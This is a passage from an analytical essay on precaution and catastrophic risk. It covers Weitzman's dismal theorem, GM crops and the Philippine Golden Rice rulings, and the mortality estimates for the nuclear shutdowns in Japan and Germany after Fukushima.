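William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change and later won a Nobel prize for this work, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus objected first to the utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. On that assumption, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might kill everyone, even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But in practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

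He also doubted that the tail was fat enough. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output fell by more than half over ten years in about 1.1% of cases, mostly because of wars and collapsing commodity prices. The probability of a fall declined as a power of its size, with an exponent between about 2.3 and 4.5 depending on the sample. With an exponent of 3, the expected loss is infinite only if *η* is at least 4, which is higher than most economists think plausible. These figures are a useful check on Weitzman's abstract model, but they come from disasters that struck particular countries while others could still trade with them and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that strikes every country.

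Nordhaus also thought that Weitzman had misused the 22 studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their 95% limits gives a range more than ten times too wide, because the small study should hardly count. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the 22 studies were more like rival models than repeated samples, and that even a 2% chance of more than 6.4°C would disturb him. Nordhaus and Weitzman each had a reasonable argument. The studies shared some data and methods, so nobody could simply pool them, but together they contained more information than any one alone.

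Another objection relied on ice cores, which show that temperature and CO₂ rose and fell together over the past 400,000 years. This was partly because warming itself releases CO₂, so a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of CO₂ on temperature. Nordhaus used the exaggerated result as an upper limit and suggested ruling out any climate sensitivity above about 12°C. Such a limit would remove the infinite expected loss but still allow catastrophic warming. Weitzman cites a physiological study which found that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose the places where more than half of humanity now lives to spells of heat that kill within about six hours.

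Weitzman came to regard infinity as "a side show". His main complaint was that standard models gave reassuring answers only because of arbitrary assumptions about extreme warming. In one version of Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19%. If the economy grew at 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9%. Nordhaus had fitted the model's damage formula to small amounts of warming and, as Weitzman acknowledged, never meant it to describe 10°C. But when a model assumes so little harm from 10°C, the small chance of extreme warming can hardly affect its results.

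Nordhaus warned that if people accepted the theorem they would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", since so many other catastrophes would qualify. Weitzman replied that he could think of only about half a dozen serious candidates, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation, runaway computer systems and the strangelets feared at Brookhaven. He said that each might deserve its own rough estimate, but that their existence was no reason to ignore climate change. He thought asteroids were much less worrying because astronomers can estimate how often they hit. His estimate of a 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming was also thousands of times higher than the chance of a very large impact over the same period.

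This reply is reasonable, but it requires evidence about each danger, as does another of Weitzman's arguments. He argued that if one expert says a house needs fire insurance and an equally credible one says it doesn't, the owner should lean towards buying it, because being wrong without insurance is much worse. That works for fires, which we know happen. Without some test of credibility, the same reasoning would always favour whoever proposed the fattest tail.

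### Whether policy can change the tail

Nordhaus pointed out that the dismal theorem contains no climate policy. An infinite expected loss cannot by itself justify a measure. For example, if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence. Other economists noted that an infinite price for the first unit of consumption saved for the future means only that people should save something. The price becomes finite once they have saved enough to guarantee their descendants a minimum.

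The economist Antony Millner examined these criticisms in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He thought the argument about savings too optimistic, because it assumes that people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. A warming climate could destroy what they set aside. He therefore extended the theorem to a policy that reduces the chance of extreme warming. Suppose that, at high temperatures *T*, the probability density falls as *T*⁻ᵍ and consumption falls as *T*⁻ᵞ. With the utility function above, the expected loss depends on

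∫ *T*^[*γ*(*η* − 1)] *T*⁻ᵍ d*T*,

which is finite only if *g* > 1 + *γ*(*η* − 1). A policy can help by making the tail thinner, which means raising *g*. If no affordable policy raises *g* enough, the expected loss is infinite whatever anyone does.

Millner also considered a physical argument against fat tails. The higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the oceans take to warm, so the temperature on any given date has an upper limit even if the eventual warming does not. But he noted that this limit rises over time. The usual damage formulas also imply that people would still consume something if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some finite temperature, and there is any chance of reaching that temperature, the result is again infinite.

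He found only the criticism of the utility function convincing. Economists can replace it with a similar function that stays finite at zero consumption, which makes the expected loss finite even with a fat tail. The thin tail can even look worse if 5°C of warming is already almost as bad as things can get. By Weitzman's own figures, if greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 700 ppm of CO₂, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 25% under the fat-tailed curve and 29% under the thin-tailed one.

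People who change the function must still decide how bad the end of civilisation would be. Temperature records cannot settle that, and surveys of what individuals would pay may not either. Millner showed that a society's combined valuation of a catastrophe can be infinite even if every member's valuation is finite, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total. He also pointed out that the standard models do not include a way to value a change in population size, which a catastrophe would surely cause.

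Simulations support a milder conclusion than the theorem does. In *High Impact, Low Probability*, Dietz (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that the results depended strongly on the tails. But under some plausible assumptions the discount rate, which Weitzman had suggested might be secondary, still mattered. Nordhaus accepted that tails deserve careful attention, and concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

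### Narrower estimates of climate sensitivity

In 1979 an American panel led by Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5–4.5°C, and after decades of further research the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. The IPCC drew on their work in 2021 when it narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C and its very likely range to 2–5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

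Researchers still disagree about the value within that range. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that climate models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C failed to reproduce the satellite-measured trend in the Earth's energy balance. The same year James Hansen and colleagues argued for about 4.5°C, well above the IPCC's best estimate. Neither result strongly supports a sensitivity of 10°C.

If we refit Weitzman's two curves to the better data, so that 50% of the probability lies above 3°C and 5% above 5°C, the fat-tailed chance of at least 10°C falls from 1.4% to about 0.2%, and the thin-tailed chance falls to about four in a billion. Extreme warming is therefore less likely under either curve, but the two estimates now differ by a factor of about 500,000, up from about 20,000, so we still don't know how unlikely it is.

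The new range also does not settle whether the expected loss is finite. In Millner's formula, Weitzman's original fat-tailed curve has a *g* of about 4, and the refitted one has a *g* of about 5.5. If *η* = 2 and damage follows Nordhaus's formula, in which *γ* is 2, the expected loss is finite when *g* exceeds 3, so it is finite for both curves. If damage rises as steeply as Weitzman later suggested, with a *γ* of about 6.7, *g* has to exceed 7.7, so the expected loss is infinite for both. The answer depends on the harm done at temperatures no human society has experienced, which research on climate sensitivity cannot determine.

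A risk with a probability of 0.2% may be worth acting on. The economist John Quiggin notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018) that people routinely insure against risks that the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", its term for a probability below 5%. For example, very few drivers expect to crash in a given year, but most would want to be insured if they did.

### Waiting for information

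If research can narrow the range, it may seem wise to wait for more of it before spending heavily. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that could be developed now or later. Development is irreversible, so only preservation keeps both options open. If people expect to learn more about the area's value, the chance to use that knowledge is a reason to preserve it, even for someone indifferent to risk. Economists now call this benefit option value.

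In climate policy, acting and waiting are both irreversible choices. Suppose there is a 10% chance that warming will be severe and cause $100 billion in damage if clean power plants are never built. Building the plants now would cost $10 billion and prevent all the damage. If the only options are to build now or never, they tie, because the expected damage without the plants is also $10 billion.

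Now suppose that everyone will learn the truth in ten years. A government that waits can build the plants then if warming is severe, but it cannot undo the damage from ten years of emissions. A government that builds now may be able to sell or reuse some of the equipment if warming turns out to be mild. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Nothing recoverable from the plants | $7 billion recoverable if warming is mild |
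|---|---|---|
| $20 billion of damage locked in by waiting | Build now: 10; wait: 3 | Build now: 3.7; wait: 3 |
| $80 billion of damage locked in by waiting | Build now: 10; wait: 9 | Build now: 3.7; wait: 9 |

The possibility of learning more can be a reason either to delay or to act early. Waiting is much better when the money spent on the plants can't be recovered and emissions do little lasting harm, while building now is much better when much of the money can be recovered and emissions do lasting harm.

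Weitzman acknowledged both irreversibilities but thought the climate's was larger. He cited calculations that if CO₂ peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 ppm after a century and 500 ppm after a thousand years. Power plants, by comparison, wear out in decades. Nordhaus placed more trust in corrections along the way. Weitzman called this trust an article of faith, since nobody had a practical way to remove CO₂ quickly on a large scale. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might cool it in an emergency, but Weitzman warned that this could have dangerous side effects.

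Waiting for better information also helps only if it arrives in time. Narrowing Charney's range took more than forty years, and if the truth in the example arrived too late to act on, waiting would cost $10 billion in every case. But governments can start with measures that are cheap or easy to reverse and do more if the evidence points to greater risk, rather than choosing between full abatement and none. New coal plants are also sunk capital, so building them while waiting for evidence makes it more expensive to change course later.

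### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

All these calculations need probabilities, even if only rough ones. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner asked when people can reasonably do without them and use maximin, which compares only the worst cases. He took three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: no reliable probabilities, little interest in further gains, and unacceptable alternatives. He added a fourth, that the threat must be realistic, so that policy would not be based on fanciful disasters. He thought climate change plausibly met all four.

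Scientists now have reliable probabilities for only some outcomes of climate change. They can give useful odds for 2°C or 4°C of warming from a given amount of CO₂, but not for 10°C, or for how well societies would cope with that much warming.

The condition of indifference to further gains is harder to meet. Rich countries could probably give up a few percent of their future income without great hardship, but hundreds of millions of people still have no electricity and need the gains from cheap energy. The condition is easier to meet if rich countries pay most of the cost.

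Severe warming would clearly be unacceptable, but even strict abatement may not rule it out. On Weitzman's fat-tailed estimates, stabilising greenhouse gases at the equivalent of only 400 ppm of CO₂ would still leave a 0.2% chance of at least 10°C of warming. If an outcome that unlikely counts as possible, the worst case is catastrophic with or without strict abatement, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Gardiner's principle therefore justifies strict abatement only if the realistic worst case is bad without it and tolerable with it.

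The case for precaution therefore depends on how much warming is realistic. Warming of 4 or 5°C is realistic, since it lies within or near the range that scientists derive from physics and past climates. Warming of 20°C is much more doubtful. Weitzman's scenario for it included a large release of methane frozen beneath the seabed, but the IPCC judged in 2021 that such deposits were very unlikely to add noticeably to emissions this century. The precautionary principle is thus a fair argument for avoiding 5°C of warming, but only weakly supports sacrificing most of the world's income to avoid 20°C.

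The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has a dull, badly paid job and is offered an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to take a plane that might crash. Maximin requires the New Yorker to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash, and by the same logic nobody should cross a road. Gardiner can answer that the conditions for using maximin are not met, because the risks of air travel are known and the better job matters a great deal.

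But Harsanyi also held that people can always form some degree of belief, and should then maximise expected utility. On this view, when Gardiner's conditions hold, maximising expected utility would usually lead to caution anyway. If the gain given up is small and the loss avoided is enormous, the threshold *C*/*L* from the benzene example is very low, and a decision-maker needs to know only that the probability exceeds it. Calling a threat "realistic" comes close to saying that its probability is above the threshold. Gardiner's principle helps when people can agree on that without agreeing on a number, but they must still decide whether an outcome such as 10°C of warming is likely enough to count.

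## Genetically modified crops and the argument from ruin

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory, often using DNA from another species. Farmers have grown such crops on a large scale since 1996, mostly maize, soybeans and cotton that resist insects or weedkillers. Weitzman's dismal theorem still relied on the economist's method of weighing gains against losses. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argued for abandoning this method for a small class of dangers that includes GM crops. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare events, and Rupert Read is a philosopher.

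### How small risks add up

Taleb and colleagues reserve precaution for harms that are both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else, including large local disasters. If a policy might ruin the whole system, they would forbid it, whatever its benefits, until its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Their model is a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. Suppose each exposure to a risk has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing ruin. By the formula behind the rule of three, the chance of surviving a thousand independent exposures is

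0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If each exposure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving ten thousand exposures is about 1 in 22,000. Any constant chance of ruin above zero makes ruin almost certain if the exposures continue long enough, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat a genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the risk is repeated and stays at about the same level. A single exposure at one in a thousand leaves a 99.9% chance of survival. If the risk starts at that level but falls by 1% with each exposure because people learn from experience, they have about a 90% chance of surviving an endless series.

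The exposures must also be independent. Suppose genetic modification as such has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal and is otherwise harmless. The first thousand GM crops then carry a combined risk of one in a thousand, not 63%, because either all of them are dangerous or all of them are safe. Much of the worry about GM crops concerns the process they share, so this is often the better model, although each inserted gene also brings some risk of its own.

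Finally, the harm must be global. A country that loses its harvest can import food and replant, but the whole world can't.

Taleb and colleagues' second argument does not depend on taking a risk repeatedly. Ruin lasts for ever, so they treat the loss as infinite, which makes the expected loss infinite at any probability above zero. But the Earth will not stay habitable for ever, so the loss is finite, though enormous. Treating losses as infinite also gives no way to choose between two policies that both carry some risk of ruin, and Jonas's absolute ban has the same problem.

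Avoiding a technology also leaves some risk of ruin. If natural hazards had a 1-in-100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, humanity would last 100,000 years on average. A technology that added one in a billion to the yearly risk would shorten that by ten years. Taleb and colleagues reply that natural risks are "practically of probability zero", because life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. They therefore ignore some risks because they are small enough, and other people may want to ignore the risk from GM crops for the same reason.

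### Why crops and not reactors

Taleb and colleagues do not class nuclear power as a risk of ruin, at least in small quantities. A reactor accident can do great damage, but engineers have studied such accidents closely, and the damage stays far below a global scale. Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power as well if it expanded so much that its risks were no longer local.

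GM plants, by contrast, reproduce and can crossbreed with wild relatives, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Almost everyone is exposed through food, since about 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans were GM in 2014. Farmers also plant a few varieties over vast areas, so a hidden flaw could strike everywhere at once. Taleb and colleagues don't specify the flaw. They hold that analysts can recognise a systemic risk from how a system is connected, without knowing the particular harm.

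The argument is weakest in its step from spread to ruin, because a gene's ability to spread shows only that its effects might be widespread. Pollen carries genes only between closely related plants, so a harmful gene in maize could not pass to wheat or rice that way. Most major crops also compete badly in the wild. A slow poison in a staple food could do terrible harm before anyone noticed it, as lead in petrol did, but people could then stop eating that variety. For GM crops to end humanity, many unrelated foods would have to fail faster than farmers could replace them, and nobody has described a plausible way for that to happen. A gene drive, which makes a wild species pass an engineered gene to nearly all its offspring, would fit the argument better.

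The US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Their committee found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It compared long-term disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten little. It found no pattern suggesting that GM food caused disease. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, although it said that long-term changes were hard to assess. Weeds and insects had evolved resistance in many places, creating a serious problem for farmers.

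Taleb and colleagues had already responded to this kind of evidence by arguing that surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. They are right that a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, thirty years without a disaster exclude only a yearly risk above about 10%. The Academies' findings are good evidence against common harms to health, but the case that the crops will not cause ruin rests on the biology.

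The committee also concluded that regulators should judge a new plant by its traits, not by the method that produced it, because conventional breeding can cause unexpected changes too. The Lenape potato contained no engineered genes, but American breeders withdrew it in 1970 after finding high levels of natural toxins in it. Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional breeding proceeds by small local steps, so mistakes die out before they spread. That describes ancient farming better than modern breeding. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most conventionally bred hybrids shared a weakness. Taleb and colleagues use the Irish potato famine to illustrate the danger of monoculture, but that danger is a reason to plant more varieties of every crop, GM or not.

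### Aubergines in the Philippine Supreme Court

The Philippines has tested the precautionary principle on GM crops in court more thoroughly than most countries. Bt aubergine carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes a protein that kills the fruit and shoot borer, the crop's worst insect pest. The University of the Philippines Los Baños began field trials in 2010. In April 2012 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked for a writ of kalikasan, a court order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

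In December 2015 the Supreme Court of the Philippines permanently banned field trials of Bt aubergine. It also struck down the government's GM regulations and halted new applications to test, grow or import GM organisms until the government issued new regulations. Under the court's rules for environmental cases, judges must apply the precautionary principle whenever there is "a lack of full scientific certainty" about whether an activity causes environmental harm, and must give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. The court found uncertainty and the possibilities of serious harm and of irreversible harm, and it placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to change the status quo.

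The Philippine rules take their wording about certainty almost unchanged from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying protection. But the Philippine rules make that lack of certainty the trigger for protection. Scientific findings are never fully certain, so this condition is nearly always met, and a mere possibility of serious harm is not much harder to show.

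The original trials had finished before the challengers sued, but the ruling barred further trials, which might have reduced the uncertainty. The university had said nobody would eat the trial aubergines, and staff would chop, boil and bury whatever they did not need for analysis. Justice Marvic Leonen agreed that the regulations were invalid, but complained that the challengers had sued almost two years too late and without the necessary scientific rigour.

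In July 2016 the court reversed itself, holding in *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications v. Greenpeace Southeast Asia* (Perlas-Bernabe, 2016) that the case was moot because the trials had ended, the permits had expired and new regulations had replaced the old ones. The court did not find that Bt aubergine was safe or that its earlier reading of the precautionary principle was wrong. But Perlas-Bernabe wrote that the trial data could be useful, and that a ruling on the merits would tend to hinder research.

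### The ruling on Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains genes from maize and a soil microbe that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer developed it in 1999 to help people who eat little besides rice. The Philippine government approved it for commercial planting in July 2021 and approved Bt aubergine the following year.

On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits. Bautista's *CA stops GMO production* reports that the judges found "no consensus" among the expert witnesses and studies on whether the crops were safe. They repeated the three conditions from 2015 and again put the burden of proof on those who wanted change. They accepted that trials had been held to study the risks, but said the crops' overall safety was still unknown. They also found that regulators did no active monitoring and waited for someone to report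 a problem. That criticism is easier to defend, because better monitoring would produce some of the missing evidence.

ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* reports that food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had approved Golden Rice. ISAAA promotes GM crops and was a party to the aubergine case, but the approvals are real. They cover the rice's safety as food, not the effects of growing it in the Philippines. A column republished in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2024) accused the judges of misreading Principle 15. It would be fairer to say that they followed domestic rules much stronger than Principle 15. Even those rules, however, require a threat to be "scientifically plausible", and expert disagreement alone does not make it so.

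In August 2024 the Court of Appeals limited its ruling to the two crops. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine variety, appealed to the Supreme Court. The Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the appeal was still pending and the ban still in force. No decision has been reported since.

Other GM crops have gone ahead. Philippine farmers were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares by February 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin, and much of it makes insecticidal proteins from the same bacterium as those in Bt aubergine. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) notes that the government approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reported that MASIPAG also objected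 to this rice, citing weak safeguards and threats to crop diversity. Under the ruin argument all of these crops should be banned, but the law has stopped only the two that somebody challenged successfully.

### What the delay may have cost

Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make them more likely to die of infections. In 2006 Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that Golden Rice could reduce the burden of the deficiency in India by between 9% and 59%, depending on how many people ate it and how much beta-carotene they got from it. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice.

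These figures are model estimates, not counts of observed deaths, and are based on the assumption that the rice was ready. In 2016, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover found that the rice was not ready and saw little support for blaming activists. One leading version had yielded poorly in field trials. Researchers later showed that its inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes, stunting the plants. This was the kind of unintended effect that worries Taleb and colleagues, but breeders noticed it and switched to another version.

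The effect of vitamin A on mortality is also uncertain. Early trials suggested that supplements cut child deaths by about a quarter, but in a trial of a million Indian children, published in 2013, the reduction was about 4% and not statistically significant. MASIPAG says that Golden Rice has too little beta-carotene to matter and that vegetables and fruit are a more dependable source. Taleb and colleagues point out that ordinary vitamin fortification is an alternative, but they object to settling the choice by cost-benefit analysis, because the risks of GM crops are largely unknown. They also liken using famine as an argument for GM crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. Without Golden Rice, other programmes reduced the share of young Philippine children with the deficiency from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, but they failed to reach the children who remained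 deficient.

The 8 billion people now alive have perhaps 320 billion years of life left between them. If the Indian estimate is right and we count only these people, a ten-year delay saves more expected years of life than it loses if Golden Rice has more than a 4-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That probability seems far too high for a rice plant with no known way of causing extinction. If we add the 10¹⁷ future people whom Kent counted in his work on colliders, the threshold falls to about 2 in 10 trillion. Nobody can show that the risk from Golden Rice, or from almost anything else, is smaller than that.

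### The black hole challenge

If the loss is large enough, then, even a far-fetched danger seems to justify any sacrifice. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) describes this as a problem for everyone who takes existential risks seriously, whichever version of precaution they favour. People never know everything relevant to a decision, so they have to decide how long to investigate before they act. They usually stop when settling the matter becomes more important than knowing more. But if the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, nothing seems more important than making sure. Each such risk would then swallow all available money and effort, like a black hole. For example, people would have to give up providing clean water in order to work on moving humanity to other stars in case of a meteorite.

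Munthe compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that if there is any chance that God exists, the prospect of infinite happiness outweighs whatever a person gives up to live a religious life. Munthe thinks that people who want urgent action on existential risks should explain either where the spending should stop or why they don't all follow Pascal's reasoning and attend mass.

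The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave three replies in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). One is that religions make incompatible demands, so the wager supports no particular conduct. Munthe answers that imaginable catastrophes also give reasons for many different actions. This is only partly true, because a food reserve helps after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a crop disease, whereas obeying one religion may mean breaking another's rules.

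Häggström also argued that the evidence for eternal damnation is much poorer than the evidence for the extinction scenarios he worries about. Munthe treats this as an appeal to a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk counts as zero. He objects that any such threshold is arbitrary, and that it is odd to dismiss a danger as uncertain when the whole case for urgency was that huge harms matter even if they are uncertain. One could instead require evidence of a certain quality, but then someone has to decide how much to spend on getting it, which was the original problem.

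Häggström's last reply was that he and others ask only for a moderate amount of research. Munthe doubts that they all do, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called for making existential risk a global priority. Even if they did, they would still have to explain why a moderate amount is enough.

Another defect of a de minimis threshold is that many risks of ruin below it can add up to one above it. Suppose a government ignores every risk below one in a million. It could approve a thousand projects, each with a 1-in-2-million chance of catastrophe, and together they would carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined risk, but someone then has to decide which projects to add together.

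Häggström's point about evidence is more defensible if we separate it from the threshold. Astronomers can search the sky to find out whether a large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, but no study could establish whether we face damnation, so more research on it would achieve nothing. One reason to stop investigating a risk, then, is that further work is unlikely to change the decision. Munthe replies in a note that this test closes some gaps but leaves most open. He is right about existential risks, because when the stakes are vast, even a tiny chance of changing the decision can seem to justify more research.

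### Munthe's two ways out

Both of Munthe's solutions limit what he calls the price of precaution, which is the total loss from a precautionary measure, including the harms it causes and the benefits it delays. One relies on the idea of an option that is good enough. For example, there might be ten ways of handling a new farming technology, from using it at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If an option in the middle is good enough, choosing less research is irresponsible, and choosing more sacrifices too much for what it adds.

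The difficulty is defining "good enough". Munthe prefers an absolute standard, though he does not say what it would be. He rejects defining it as a compromise between the available options, because a danger of extinction would push the compromise towards spending everything. That definition also gives strange results in other cases. If people already lived to 300, hardly any risk would be worth taking to reach 400, but if they lived to 30, even the best option might not be good enough.

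His other solution is based on human psychology. People are reluctant to start a vast project with no clear end, and once they start one, they find reasons to continue. Without limits, they will either ignore existential risks or devote too much to lesser ones. Munthe proposes setting in advance the points at which an investigation will end or be abandoned. These points may be somewhat arbitrary, since they only have to work reasonably well. He considers this solution slightly more promising.

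Setting a limit does not refute the black hole argument, because someone convinced that the stakes are almost unlimited could always object that the limit came too soon. But it would suit Golden Rice, where the stakes are much smaller. Regulators could allow planting in a few monitored areas for a fixed number of years, and state beforehand which findings about gene flow, yields and children's vitamin A levels would end the programme and which would let it expand.

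## Nuclear shutdowns and the harm done by precaution

Estimates of the harm done by delaying Golden Rice are projections, because hardly anyone has eaten the rice. The harm done by closing nuclear reactors is easier to study, because there are records of power generation, electricity bills and deaths. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan then idled all its reactors, and Germany closed eight of its seventeen. Economists later tried to estimate how many people died because of these shutdowns.

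Japan's 54 reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Operators stopped them one by one for routine maintenance and could not get approval to restart them, so by May 2012 none was running. Two then ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015, under stricter safety rules. Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2025. In February 2025 the government dropped its policy of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of getting about 20% of electricity from it by 2040.

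Germany had decided long before 2010 to give up nuclear power, but that year Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After Fukushima, it reversed course and set a 2022 deadline for closing the last ones. The final reactors went offline in April 2023, according to *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the campaign group WePlanet. The governing parties' 2025 coalition agreement contains no plan to reopen the reactors.

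### Deaths from cold in Japan

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines the effects of replacing nuclear power with imported fossil fuels in Japan. Electricity prices rose by up to 38%, with the increase varying by region because utilities had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. The paper compares prices, electricity use, temperatures and deaths in 21 large cities. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity in cold weather, and more of them died during very cold spells. The paper estimates that the higher prices led to about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014.

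The cities held 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be about 4,600 deaths, but rural homes may differ. The method also assumes that nothing else connected with the shutdowns changed deaths in the regions where prices rose most. That is a strong assumption, because the government was also urging people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that these appeals explained most of the fall in electricity use, and linked them to more deaths on very hot days.

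Neidell and colleagues concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. They compared an estimated 1,280 deaths from the shutdown with 1,232 from the evacuation, a difference too small to mean much. The official count of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300, many of them frail people who died after leaving hospitals and care homes. Radiation has killed far fewer. A United Nations scientific committee found no documented harm from radiation to residents' health, and John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated in 2012 that it would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The journal version of Neidell and colleagues' study, published in 2021, has a milder title, and its abstract omits the comparison with the accident.

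The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because idling the reactors could prevent only future accidents, not deaths the evacuation had already caused. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, or one per 7,250 reactor-years. If Japan avoided about 150 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2014, it avoided an expected 0.02 such accidents, or about 50 deaths at roughly 2,400 per accident. To save 1,280 lives, the idle reactors would have had to be about 25 times as dangerous as the world average. That is hard to rule out for a badly protected plant on an exposed coast, but it is not plausible for all of them.

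Deaths are only part of the harm, however. The accident also drove about 160,000 people from their homes and contaminated towns and farmland.

### Fossil fuel in place of German reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the social cost of the German closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Jarvis (2020) describes an earlier version in detail in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*. The three economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power stations between 2010 and 2019 to predict each station's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions. They then ran the model with and without the closures. On data held back from training, it explained about 96% of the variation in stations' yearly output, but it was much less accurate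 for hourly output.

The closures removed an average of 56 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 17 TWh, lignite 6, gas 6 and oil 2, while net imports rose by 14. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that total output from fossil-fuel stations still fell over the period, but by less than it would have if the reactors had kept running.

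Jarvis and his co-authors estimated the annual deaths caused by the closures in two ways. First, they multiplied each station's extra output by its emissions rate and applied published estimates of the harm from pollution at large European coal plants, which gave about 700 deaths. Second, they compared daily output with readings from air monitors up to 250 kilometres away and applied the results of a European study of pollution and mortality, which gave about 370. Neither estimate includes deaths in neighbouring countries that generated more power for Germany.

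The thesis uses the higher figure. Valuing each life at €2.56 million gives a cost of €1.8 billion a year, and higher operating costs add €1.2 billion. Illness adds a little, and lower risks from accidents and waste reduce the cost by about €0.2 billion, for a total of about €3 billion. Changing the main assumptions gives a range of €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion, and the value placed on a life affects the total most. The first draft, in 2019, put the cost at $12 billion a year and the deaths at 1,100, which implies more than $7 million per death.

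The largest dispute is over what Germany would have done without the closures. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the exit sped up investment in wind and solar power so much that it did not raise carbon emissions overall. Jarvis assumed, rather than estimated, that the exit would bring an extra 30 TWh a year of renewable power by 2020. Doubling that figure leaves little extra pollution by the end of the period, which greatly reduces the health damage. The total cost hardly changes, however, because the additional wind and solar plants were expensive at the time.

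Other estimates differ partly for the same reason. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, calculated that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths, which is close to the total that Jarvis's higher rate would give over nearly nine years. WePlanet puts the figure at 19,200 by comparing what happened with a scenario in which new renewables replaced fossil fuels instead of reactors. Germany could have chosen that path, but it is much less certain that it would have.

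### How likely an accident would have to be

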